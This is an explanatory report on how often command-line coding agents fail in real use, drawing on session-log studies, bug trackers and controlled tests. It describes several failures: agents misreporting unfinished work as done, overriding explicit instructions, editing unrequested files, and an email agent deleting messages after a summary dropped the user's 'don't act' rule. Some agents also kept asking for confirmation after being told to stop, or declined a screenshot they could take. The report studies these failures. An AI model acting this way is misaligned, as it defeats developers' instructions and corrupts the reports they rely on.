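# How reliable command-line coding agents are in real use: recurring failures and the evidence on their frequency

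## What is a command-line coding agent, and what would make it reliable?

A command-line coding agent is a program that runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. The developer writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project, edits files and runs programs on the developer's own machine. A language model chooses each step until it judges the task done. The best-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to its consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, according to its *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. It is moving those users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, while holders of paid API keys keep their access, according to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026). Older studies of Gemini CLI therefore describe a tool that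 many individual users have since had to stop using.

Users complain that these agents lose track of tasks, ignore instructions, change the wrong files and report success when they have failed. To find out how common these failures are, we need to know how the agents work and what to count.

### The agent loop

All three programs run the same basic cycle. The example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* begins when a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a source code file.

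1. The program sends the model a prompt. It contains the developer's request, some standing instructions, a list of the tools available and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for one action. Here it requests the command that runs the project's tests. The program runs the command and returns the output: three failures.
3. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the matching test file, and the program supplies them.
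4. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second test run. All three tests pass.
5. The model replies with text and no tool call. The text states that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The loop ends, and the developer reads the message.

That last message is the work report, the agent's own account of what it did and what the result is, and it also stops the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Codex CLI, which keeps running tool calls until the model stops requesting them and writes to the user instead. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude Code stops when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context.

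The basic loop has no separate step that checks the work report against the files. In the example, the model ran the tests again before writing its report, but if it had skipped that call, the loop could still have ended with the same sentence.

### The model and the harness

The model in this cycle only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tool calls (such as opening a file or running a test), manages its context and asks the user for permission. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are models that run inside them.

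The distinction matters because either part can fail. A model can pick the wrong command, and a harness can mishandle the right one. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, cite a user's complaint that Codex displayed the text of a code change when it should have applied it. To the user, both faults look like an agent that did not do its job. Zhang and colleagues divide the typical tool into six parts:

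- the user interface
- the management of prompts and context
- communication with the model and planning
- the routing of tool calls
- the execution of commands
- the storage of state and memory

Most of that list is conventional software, with conventional bugs.

The information a model has about its task depends on what the harness sends. Bolin explains that at each step in Codex CLI, the harness resends the earlier prompt with the newest tool result added at the end, so the prompt grows with every file read and test run. Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and a long task with hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Before that happens, the harness usually replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

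Each new session, or continuous conversation between user and agent, starts with a fresh context window, so developers keep lasting instructions in a project file that the harness loads each time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* names this file CLAUDE.md and adds that Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, a file that projects keep for other coding agents. Such a file might list the project's naming conventions or forbid changes to a certain folder. The model receives these instructions as text in its prompt. The harness does not enforce them, so whether they are followed depends on the model's behaviour.

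### Permission modes and the sandbox

Developers can use two other controls to enforce limits on the agent. A permission mode sets which actions the agent may take without asking first. A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most file edits and shell commands (instructions typed in a terminal). Another mode accepts file edits automatically, and in plan mode the agent proposes changes without editing the source code. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as risky. Interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise. A bypass mode removes nearly all the checks. Gemini CLI has similar settings, and Google's *Core concepts* calls the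 most permissive one YOLO, for "You Only Look Once".

Codex CLI relies more visibly on the sandbox. By default, the operating system blocks network access for commands that Codex runs and lets them write only within the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that the same limits apply to programs that Codex launches, such as package managers and test runners. Codex works without interruption within these limits and asks for approval when a task requires going beyond them.

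Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people don't watch coding agents very closely. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command shown in one prompt partway through the session. The testers were working in an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result as part of its case for auto mode. Even allowing generously for both limitations, approval of a permission prompt is weak evidence that a person has considered the action.

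### What is different about the terminal

Claude Code also runs inside code editors, where Anthropic says it uses the same loop. A terminal agent differs more from older editor assistants, which suggest code for the file on the screen and leave the developer to accept or reject each suggestion. The agent takes on a whole task and can run any command the developer could, within the limits of its permissions and sandbox. On many machines, those commands include git (the standard system for recording and sharing versions of code), deployment scripts and the tools that control cloud servers.

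*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, most of them with Claude Code. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' tool calls, and 12.6% of user prompts asked for git operations. About one request in a thousand kept an agent busy for nearly an hour or longer, though agents usually finished far sooner.

The longer an agent works without review, the more time a mistake has to spread before anyone checks. Giving the agent wider access also makes some mistakes harder to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot undo changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems.

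### Reliability and capability

For a given kind of work, an agent's reliability is the rate at which it does what the user asked, stays within the limits the user set, and reports the result truthfully.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had also said not to change the test file. An agent might leave one of the three tests failing, rewrite the test file to make all three pass, or fix auth.ts correctly but report a full test run that it never did. The last case still counts as a failure even though the code is correct, because the developer will rely on a false report when deciding what to check next. Checking only the finished code would miss this failure.

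The words "for a stated kind of work" are there because people use these agents for very different things. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, the most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts. Writing new code and debugging each accounted for 12.1%. A success rate for bug fixes covers a minority of that work, and there is no good reason to assume it applies to the rest.

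Capability is what an agent can do at its best. It is easy to confuse with reliability, since both are often reported as a percentage of tasks solved. Baumann and colleagues mention reports that agents now succeed on half of the coding tasks that take a person 12 hours. This is remarkable capability, but a developer who hands over such a task has an even chance of not getting it done. Similarly, an agent that fixes a bug in one attempt out of five is capable of fixing it, but most users make only one attempt. Tests that repeat the same task many times can measure the difference between capability and reliability.

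A more capable model may well be more reliable too, but that has to be shown for each part of the definition. A model can get better at writing code without getting better at leaving a forbidden folder alone or reporting accurately what it has tested.

### Every failure rate needs a unit

Suppose a log covers 10 sessions and 100 turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it hands control back. Eight of the turns contain one failure each, and all eight are in the same 3 sessions.

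| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one failure | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Turns with a failure | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Average failures per session | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.8 |

All three results are correct. A writer could report that the agent fails in 30% of cases or in 8% of cases, and without the denominator (the total number of sessions, turns, reports or claims by which failures are divided), a reader could not tell that both figures describe the same log.

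Neither the failure rate per turn nor the rate per session can be calculated from the other. If all 8 failures had happened in one session, the rate per turn would still be 8%, but only 10% of sessions would contain a failure. If they had been spread over 8 sessions, 80% of sessions would. The rate per session is more useful for judging whether an afternoon's work is likely to go wrong at some point, and the rate per turn is more useful for deciding how often to check on the agent.

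Anthropic and Bolin define "turn" differently. In its developer documentation, Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as one turn and the closing message as another, so the repair of auth.ts takes four turns. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's reply as one turn, so the same repair would take only one. An agent that botched it would have failed in one turn out of four by Anthropic's count and in one out of one by Bolin's.

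Counting failures against smaller units lowers the percentage further. The dataset of Baumann and colleagues contains about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or nearly nine calls per prompt. At that ratio, the invented log would contain about 870 tool calls, and its 8 failures would be less than 1% of them. None of these rates accounts for severity, so a misnamed variable and a deleted database each count as one failure.

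### Four kinds of evidence

User reports, such as forum posts, social media complaints and news stories about lost data, are the most vivid evidence. A good report can establish that a failure happened and sometimes how. But we can't use these reports to estimate how often agents fail, because hardly anyone writes about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Bug trackers, the public lists where users report faults to a tool's makers, are more orderly. Zhang and colleagues read and classified 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all closed by December 12, 2025. Because the study counts reports rather than uses, it can show what share of reported bugs involves failed commands, for example, but not how often commands fail. Zhang and colleagues also removed duplicate reports, which is sensible for a catalogue of faults but discards some evidence of how many people met each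 one. They did not generally treat a model's one-off mistakes as bugs, although those mistakes are a large part of what users complain about. Their set contains 2,343 reports for Claude Code and 329 for Gemini CLI, but this does not show that Claude Code fails more, because we don't know how much people used each tool or how readily they reported its faults.

Recorded sessions provide the closest thing to a real failure rate because they include uneventful work as well as failures. Baumann and colleagues have the prompts, the tool calls and the code that developers finally kept. They rate success per session but count users' corrections and complaints per turn. The sessions come from developers who chose to install a logging tool and who work on public code, and these developers may differ from programmers at a bank, for example. Because there were far too many sessions to read by hand, the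 researchers used language models to label them and checked a sample of the labels against human judgement.

In controlled tests, researchers give agents a fixed set of tasks and check every result in the same way. Because they choose the tasks, they know the exact denominator for any failure rate, and they can repeat a task to see whether the outcome changes. These tests are less realistic than everyday use, since the tasks tend to come with complete instructions and a clear right answer. Baumann and colleagues argue that strong results on such tasks do not carry over to everyday use. Scores can also leave out what a user most wants to know. *Claude Code vs Codex* (2026), a comparison published in Journal du Net, lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with the same score, 59.6, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test made up of tasks in a terminal. A developer cannot tell from those scores which of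 the two more often edits a file that she told it to leave alone.

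## Which failures appear in recorded sessions?

Session logs record developers' objections to what an agent has done, so researchers can count them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched for such objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository is a project's code and its history). The study is much stronger evidence on the kinds of failure developers meet than on how often agents fail.

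About 12,200 of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor and about 8,300 in command-line agents. Claude Code accounts for 6,648 of the command-line sessions, Codex for 517 and Gemini CLI for 39, so the command-line figures mostly describe Claude Code. All the developers chose to make their logs public.

### How a complaint becomes an episode

Tang and colleagues count misalignment episodes, which are breakdowns between developer and agent that are visible in the log through the developer's pushback. Pushback is a message that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. They don't count faults that drew no pushback, and they normally count repeated pushback about the same fault as one episode.

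The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, as an "LLM judge" to find the episodes. It read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It identified 29,896 candidate breakdowns and gave each a short description with quotations from the log.

Many of the candidate failures were wrong. In a sample of 100, the researchers found cases where the judge had flagged behaviour the developer never objected to, or had blamed the agent based on facts missing from the log. They therefore had the model check whether the quotations supported each description, which left 16,118 candidates (54%). The largest group of rejected candidates (36%) were claims that the agent had not carried out an action, where the log lacked the tool output needed to check this.

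Two people then reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged about 93% of them genuine. Annotators also checked 30 sessions for episodes the judge had missed and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average, so the judge probably found most of the episodes that fit the definition.

The total still depends a good deal on the wording of the second prompt. When Tang and colleagues removed its list of reasons for rejecting a candidate, the share of candidates kept in a test rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the extra episodes by hand and found that 27 were false. The stricter prompt was clearly better, but a team using the looser one would have reported about a third more episodes from the same logs.

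The judge also labelled each episode by the form of the failure, its cause, the damage and the repair. Its accuracy averaged 0.82 on 100 episodes that people had also labelled. The percentages for form deserve the most trust, because the judge's accuracy was 0.84 for form, 0.72 for cause and 0.64 for the severity of the damage. The human annotators also found severity hard to judge, and agreed with each other on it in 71% of cases.

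### Seven forms of failure

The table gives each form's share of the episodes in its own setting, with an example that Tang and colleagues describe.

| Form | What the agent does | Example | Command line | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an instruction that the developer stated | The developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column. The agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. | 49.49% | 32.26% |
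| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreports the state of its own work | The agent reported all ten parts of a task complete. The developer then got an error about a missing database column. | 26.66% | 20.36% |
| Misread intent | Fills a gap in the request wrongly | The developer asked for a list to be split into pages. The agent built endless scrolling, and the developer could not find the next page. | 24.31% | 28.39% |
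| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstands the code or the fault | A build failed on errors in certain files. The agent replied that those files did not exist and blamed outdated settings. | 9.30% | 12.78% |
| Faulty implementation | Attempts the right task but writes incorrect code | The developer asked for more tests. One new test expected the year 1961 where the function returns 1936. | 8.49% | 22.89% |
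| Overreach | Goes beyond the request | The developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the format instead of explaining. | 7.80% | 11.50% |
| Execution error | Issues a malformed command or tool call | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's terminal did not accept. | 4.32% | 2.09% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because 30% of episodes have more than one label. The slide example counts as both overreach and misread intent. The percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions, so about half of the command-line episodes involved a broken instruction.

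Constraint violation is a broad category. It includes agents that keep asking for confirmation after the developer has told them to stop, mark tasks as done without the required approval, or run destructive commands without permission. The judge also seems to have stretched the definition in places. The researchers' rules require the developer to have stated the constraint explicitly, but in their published example of this failure, an agent damages a cloud login system and the constraint is described as one that "should have been inferred". Some of the 49.49% may therefore belong under misread intent.

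*Wink* (2026), a separate study, uses similar categories, including instructions not followed and changes nobody requested. Its data come from a code editor where users can mark an agent's work "Like" or "Dislike". It adds a category for infinite loops, in which an agent repeats nearly the same tool call three or more times in a row without making progress. Tang and colleagues have no separate category for loops, and would count one under another category only if the developer complained about it.

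### What the causes explain

The most common cause on the command line, at 48.50% of episodes, is "instruction-following failure". The judge was to use this label when an agent disobeyed a clear instruction and no more specific cause explained the lapse. The label covers 73.68% of constraint violations across both settings, and in those episodes it does little more than restate the failure, such as when an agent edits a folder it was told not to touch.

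In another 22.94% of command-line episodes, the judge could not determine a cause. Across both settings, it could not determine one for about half of the faulty implementations and inaccurate self-reports. Chat logs often contain the complaint but not the test output or project files that would explain it. Context loss, where an agent forgets or disregards a decision made earlier in the conversation, accounts for 4.18% of command-line episodes.

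Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of misread intentions to requests that left out something important. In the pagination example, which is typical, the developer would probably have received "next" and "previous" buttons by asking for them. They trace 41.01% of wrong diagnoses to agents that acted before gathering enough information about the project. In 2.44% of all episodes, the agent's default behavior overrode a stated preference. One agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a browser tool that could take one.

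These causes need different remedies. Fuller instructions should reduce misunderstandings, and requiring the agent to read the relevant files first might prevent some wrong diagnoses. Neither would do much to stop an agent from ignoring a clear instruction.

### Cost and repair

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer spent extra effort and lost trust in the agent, but the judge found no damage to the project or the system. The developer had to reread the work, repeat an instruction or stop relying on what the agent reported. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

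The first two groups are hard to separate reliably. Severity was the judge's least accurate label, and the task with the missing database column counts as "effort and trust only" even though the feature failed when the developer used it. Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two models' labels differed most on whether an episode had caused reversible damage or none, but both labeled fewer than 2% of episodes as hard-to-reverse damage. The 90.50% figure could therefore change by several points with another judge, but the finding that severe damage is rare among these episodes looks fairly secure. Neither model could detect damage that a developer discovered after the session ended.

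Only 9.33% of the episodes in the study, or 1,504, had a visible resolution. Of these, 91.49% were resolved after the developer pushed back, 5.52% when the developer took over, and 2.99% when the agent corrected itself without being prompted. Repairs after pushback therefore make up about 8.5% of all episodes. The logs don't show whether or how the rest were resolved, partly because a developer who gets a working fix tends to move on to the next request without confirming it.

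The method also biases the 91.49% figure upwards, because Tang and colleagues find episodes by looking for developer pushback. A mistake that an agent fixed before the developer objected would usually not be counted, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own errors.

An experiment gives better evidence that outside correction matters, because the experimenters can check every request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real repositories. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. When asked to review work, they could barely tell whether it was correct. Their performance partly recovered after a single outside message that the work was wrong, but not after a fresh start without that message. The dependence on pushback in Tang's data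 is therefore probably real, even though it can't be measured from the logs.

### Are terminals safer than editors?

Tang and colleagues found 0.051 failure episodes per developer message for command-line agents and 0.132 for editor agents. By this measure, editor agents fail more than twice as often.

The comparison depends on the denominator. The published shares imply about 5,700 command-line episodes and 10,400 editor episodes, so approximate rates per session can also be calculated.

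| Measure | Command line | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per 100 user turns | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| Episodes per 100 sessions | 68 | 85 |
| Constraint violations per 100 user turns | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Constraint violations per 100 sessions | 34 | 28 |

Per session, the editor's overall disadvantage shrinks to a quarter, and constraint violations become *more* common on the command line. The reason is that command-line sessions contain more user turns, with a median of 5 against 3, and some are far longer. (These rates are averages, not the percentage of sessions with a failure.)

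Agents also tend to do more work per turn on the command line than in an editor, where developers often ask for one small change at a time. This gives the agent more chances to fail in each turn, while the developer has fewer chances to notice and object. A low rate of complaints could therefore reflect good work or light supervision, and researchers cannot tell which from the logs.

When command-line mistakes cause damage, the damage also spreads further than it does in editors. Of the damaging command-line episodes, 31.03% affected the wider project, such as its version history, compared with 12.70% in editors. Another 7.82% affected something outside the developer's machine, such as a live website, compared with 1.60% in editors. That is roughly 34 command-line episodes with outside damage and 15 in editors, or about 4 and 1 per 1,000 sessions. These numbers are small, but the command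 line does worse than editors on this measure, whereas it does better on the rate per turn.

No one assigned developers to the editor or the command line, either. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups use different agents for different tasks. The contrasts in form remained when they compared editor and command-line sessions from a single source, with constraint violations making up 44.75% of command-line episodes and 32.26% of editor episodes. The choice of dataset therefore can't be the whole explanation, but differences in agents and tasks could still explain the contrasts.

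### Why another count is nine times higher

The command-line rate of 0.051 seems hard to reconcile with Baumann and colleagues' finding that Claude Code users push back after roughly 46% of prompts. Most of Tang's command-line sessions came from an earlier release of Baumann's dataset, so differences between the users studied can explain little of the gap.

The two teams counted different things. Baumann and colleagues labelled each prompt and counted any correction, rejection or report of failure. Tang and colleagues told their judge to record only breakdowns that materially impeded the developer, to prefer fewer and better-supported episodes, and to discard doubtful ones. A developer who sends five messages about one bug could add five to the first count and one to the second.

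Even deciding whether a message is pushback requires a rule. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, gives examples. A user asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead. That is a change of mind, since the agent did what the user originally wanted. Another user runs the agent's code and pastes in the error message without comment. That counts as a rejection because the agent's code produced the error.

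The higher figure is the better estimate of how often developers have to steer an agent. Tang's lower figure is closer to the rate of breakdowns serious enough to set the work back, though some went unreported.

### Failures that come back

A session was more likely to contain an episode if the previous session in the same repository had contained at least one. The probability was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any.

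The same form of failure also tends to recur in neighbouring sessions. Tang and colleagues measured this with lift, the observed frequency of a combination divided by the frequency expected by chance. A value above 1 means the two occur together more often than that. Among neighbouring sessions that both had episodes, execution errors followed execution errors at 4.10 times the chance rate, and faulty implementations followed each other at 1.61 times. Execution errors probably recur because an agent that uses the wrong kind of terminal command in one session is likely to use it again in the next if nobody has changed the setup or written down a correction.

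*Built on Broken Assumptions* found that failures also persist when the agent does not notice a mistake and later requests build on it. But the difference between 0.519 and 0.336 does not prove that mistakes in one session cause mistakes in the next. Some developers complain more readily than others, and some projects are harder, and either would produce the same pattern.

Misread intent and overreach occur in the same session more often than chance would predict (lift 1.39), as do faulty implementations and inaccurate self-reports (1.20). Constraint violations and faulty implementations occur together less often than chance would predict (0.71). Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that following instructions and writing correct code are distinct abilities. That is plausible, but part of the effect could come from combining command-line and editor sessions, because constraint violations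 are most common on the command line and faulty implementations in editors.

### A falling rate and rising shares

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as shares of all episodes, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations shrank. These figures do not show that agents are getting worse at following instructions, because a category's share can grow even while it occurs less often per turn.

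| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| User turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All episodes | 100 | 50 |
| Constraint violations | 30 | 20 |
| Constraint violations as a share of episodes | 30% | 40% |
| Constraint violations per 100 user turns | 3 | 2 |

Constraint violations can make up a growing share of failures even if the agent breaks fewer instructions than before, as long as its other failures fall faster. Tang and colleagues report trends for the share of each form of failure and for the overall rate, but not for the rate of each form, so it is unclear whether developers now encounter more or fewer broken instructions per turn than in early 2025.

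A shift from editors to the command line could account for a good part of the overall decline. The fitted trend is a drop of about 12 episodes per 100 user turns over the whole period. Command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, became more common in the later months. A complete switch from editors to terminals would by itself lower the rate by about 8 per 100 turns, from 13.2 to 5.1. The actual switch was only partial, so its effect would have been smaller. The researchers give no separate trend in the overall rate for each setting.

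They did separate the two settings when reporting the shares. The growth in constraint violations holds up in both. The share of inaccurate self-reports also trended upwards in each setting, but neither trend is statistically significant. Inaccurate self-reports make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions than in the other setting, so adding more command-line sessions would raise their combined share even if agents had not changed.

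Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the shift. Model developers can automatically reward an agent when its code passes the tests, but rewarding it for respecting a preference or describing its work honestly is harder. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes the compatible point that, according to industry reports and developer surveys, difficulty communicating with an agent, steering it and checking its work often limits users more than incorrect code does. The training explanation fits the pattern for constraint violations well, but neither source tests it.

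### What developers fix in silence

A developer who sees a bad edit can undo it or correct it by hand without telling the agent. The log then looks the same as if the agent had done the job properly. Baumann and colleagues found that people deleted 29.8% of agent-written code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Much of that code may have been experimental or no longer needed, so the figure is not a failure rate, but it could include many rejections that developers never mentioned in a message.

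Tang and colleagues kept only episodes in which the developer complained, and this requirement seems to have had a large effect on their count of overreach. They kept roughly 1,640 episodes of overreach but discarded about 2,060 candidates in which an agent did something the developer had not asked for, with no sign that the developer minded. Some developers in the discarded cases were no doubt happy with the extra work, and others may never have noticed it.

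Controlled tests can detect overreach even when no user objects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) checks whether agents stay within the limits of a task. It found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.50% of cases on file-management tasks and left behind unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. These are the highest rates found, not averages, and a stray draft file is often harmless. But the agents frequently appeared to have completed the task, so checking only the end result would not have revealed the problem, and a busy developer could easily miss it too.

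Developers are also more likely to complain about some forms of failure than others. They are likely to complain when an agent ignores a direct instruction, but to fix a small coding error themselves. A developer who believes a false work report won't complain until they learn it is false, which may be after the session has ended. Constraint violations therefore probably make up less than the 49.49% recorded when counted as a share of all command-line failures, and faulty implementation more than the 8.49%.

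## Why do agents lose track of a task or drop an instruction?

About half of the command-line episodes that Tang and colleagues found involve a broken instruction. Sometimes the agent has forgotten the instruction, because the text is no longer in the context window. At other times the agent has disregarded it, meaning the text is still there but the model does something else. The developer sees the same result either way, such as an edit to a folder she said to leave alone. Saving the instruction in a file that the harness reloads will fix forgetting, but it won't help if the model already had the text.

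### What happens when the context window fills

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that compaction usually starts when a session has filled around 90–95% of the context window, and that the model itself writes the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of agents' source code, found this kind of summarising in both Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. Codex CLI can compact before it starts on a new user message or mid-turn, while it is still running tools. If it compacts mid-turn, the developer has no chance to repeat a rule before the agent continues.

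What survives depends on where the developer wrote the instruction. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives these rules:

| Where the instruction is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Claude Code reads the file from disk again |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule that covers only certain files | Claude Code reloads it when the agent next works on a matching file |
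| A message in the conversation | Only the summary can preserve it |

Current versions of Claude Code reload the full text of the main CLAUDE.md after compaction, so compaction is usually not why an agent starts breaking a rule in that file, though developers sometimes blame it. Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. This gives work in progress some protection that a remark in the chat does not get.

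Most sessions are never compacted. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, detected compaction in 4.5% of 2,676 Claude sessions and 18.4% of 1,589 Codex sessions, and linked the difference to Codex's shorter context window. Compacted sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each.

### A rule lost in one compaction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the whole sequence in an experiment with an email agent. The agent could list, read and delete messages, and its loop works like a coding agent's.

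1. The user asks the agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and adds "don't act until I tell you to." The agent makes suggestions and deletes nothing.
2. The conversation passes 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the harness compacts it. The summary omits the rule. It also describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.
3. The user sends a message such as "continue", which tells the agent to carry on but does not authorise any deletion.
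4. The agent deletes ten emails.

The summary had changed a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete, so an agent working only from that summary was following its instructions. A similar error in a coding task could make the agent skip a planned step because the summary recorded it as finished. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

Wang and colleagues ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random starting points with five versions of the "continue" message. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. From their figures, agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%).

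When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, 13 agents still deleted emails. The experiment was designed to demonstrate forgetting, but these agents disregarded a rule they had just received. The misleading description of the task was still in the summary and may have contributed. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, and stronger models may forget or disregard instructions less often.

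### What summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues studied 44 Claude Code sessions of real coding work from Baumann and colleagues' dataset, each with at least one compaction. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that developers had stated and that still applied. A model then judged whether the next summary conveyed each one. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints according to this judge, and 24.5% according to a second judge from another company.

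The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a record of what it must not do. An agent can also recover a lost feature requirement by reading the half-finished code, but the project files won't show that the developer wanted to review each phase unless somebody wrote it down.

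Wang and colleagues report far heavier losses. The compactors they tested kept 17% of planted constraints on average, and none kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks. The gap is probably because Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open models, whereas Salle and colleagues read summaries that Claude Code had produced, and because Salle's 269 constraints include many feature requirements, which are the easiest kind to keep. For someone using Claude Code, the better estimate is that each compaction loses about one instruction in five, or one in three for instructions about how to work.

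Summaries lose more instructions after repeated compactions. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules, including a ban on using the internet. Summaries omitted an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule cannot be recovered once it is dropped. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

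Forcing compaction earlier and more often made no measurable difference to how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed on long tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark, where the earliest compaction lowered its score from about 0.60 to 0.38. An agent that keeps its progress in files can usually resume the task afterwards. This fits a common complaint that the agent stays on task but no longer works the way the developer asked.

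### Instructions that never reach the agent

A new session begins without the old conversation, so the agent has only what the harness loads from files and saved notes. In Codex CLI, a user can reload an earlier session's full transcript with one command or start a new one with another, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

Claude Code's notes are called auto memory. The model chooses what to save during a session, and the harness later loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. Longer notes stay in separate files that the agent may not open. All the notes stay on one machine, so a developer who corrects the agent on her laptop can see it repeat the mistake on her desktop, or on the laptop if the model did not save the correction.

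An agent can also miss instructions because it never loads the file that contains them. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md there, and a private CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. So if a developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops reading the team's shared rules in her sessions unless she changes a setting.

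Instructions can also be lost when the main agent hands part of a job, such as searching a large codebase, to a subagent, which is a second agent with its own context window. The subagent ordinarily doesn't see the main conversation or the main agent's saved notes, and some subagents also start without the project's instruction files. If the developer said "don't change the database" in chat and the main agent leaves that out of its handover, the subagent doesn't receive the instruction. Information can also be lost on the way back because, as Anthropic explains, the main agent receives only a summary of the subagent's work. How often either handover fails is unknown. Tang and colleagues merged subagents' output into the main agent's turns before labelling, so their data don't show how often these failures occur.

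Some teams put detailed policies in a separate document and expect the agent to consult it, which appears to be unreliable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs.

### Instructions that arrive and still fail

According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), once a harness has loaded an AGENTS.md file, the text stays in the agent's prompt throughout the loop. If an agent breaks a rule from that file, this is therefore better evidence that it disregarded the rule than if it breaks one from an old chat message, which may no longer be in the prompt.

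*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) inserted policies into instruction files in four writing styles and tested whether agents in Claude Code followed them. Claude Opus 5 followed them 78.0% of the time in the best style and 64.2% in the worst, while Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 71.6% to 17.3%. Wording made a large difference for Sonnet 5, but even Opus 5 with the best wording failed to follow more than a fifth of the policies.

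Anthropic's documentation points to some possible reasons. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the system prompt that sets out the model's basic instructions. If two instruction files conflict, the model may follow either one. A project's commit rules can also compete with Claude Code's default commit guidance, which a developer has to switch off separately.

Anthropic advises users to keep each configuration file under 200 lines and to organise it under headings. This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) noted that no controlled comparison had validated such common guidance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and detected no effect of file structure on compliance. He found that the agent became less likely to comply as it wrote more functions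 in a session, but he treated that result as exploratory.

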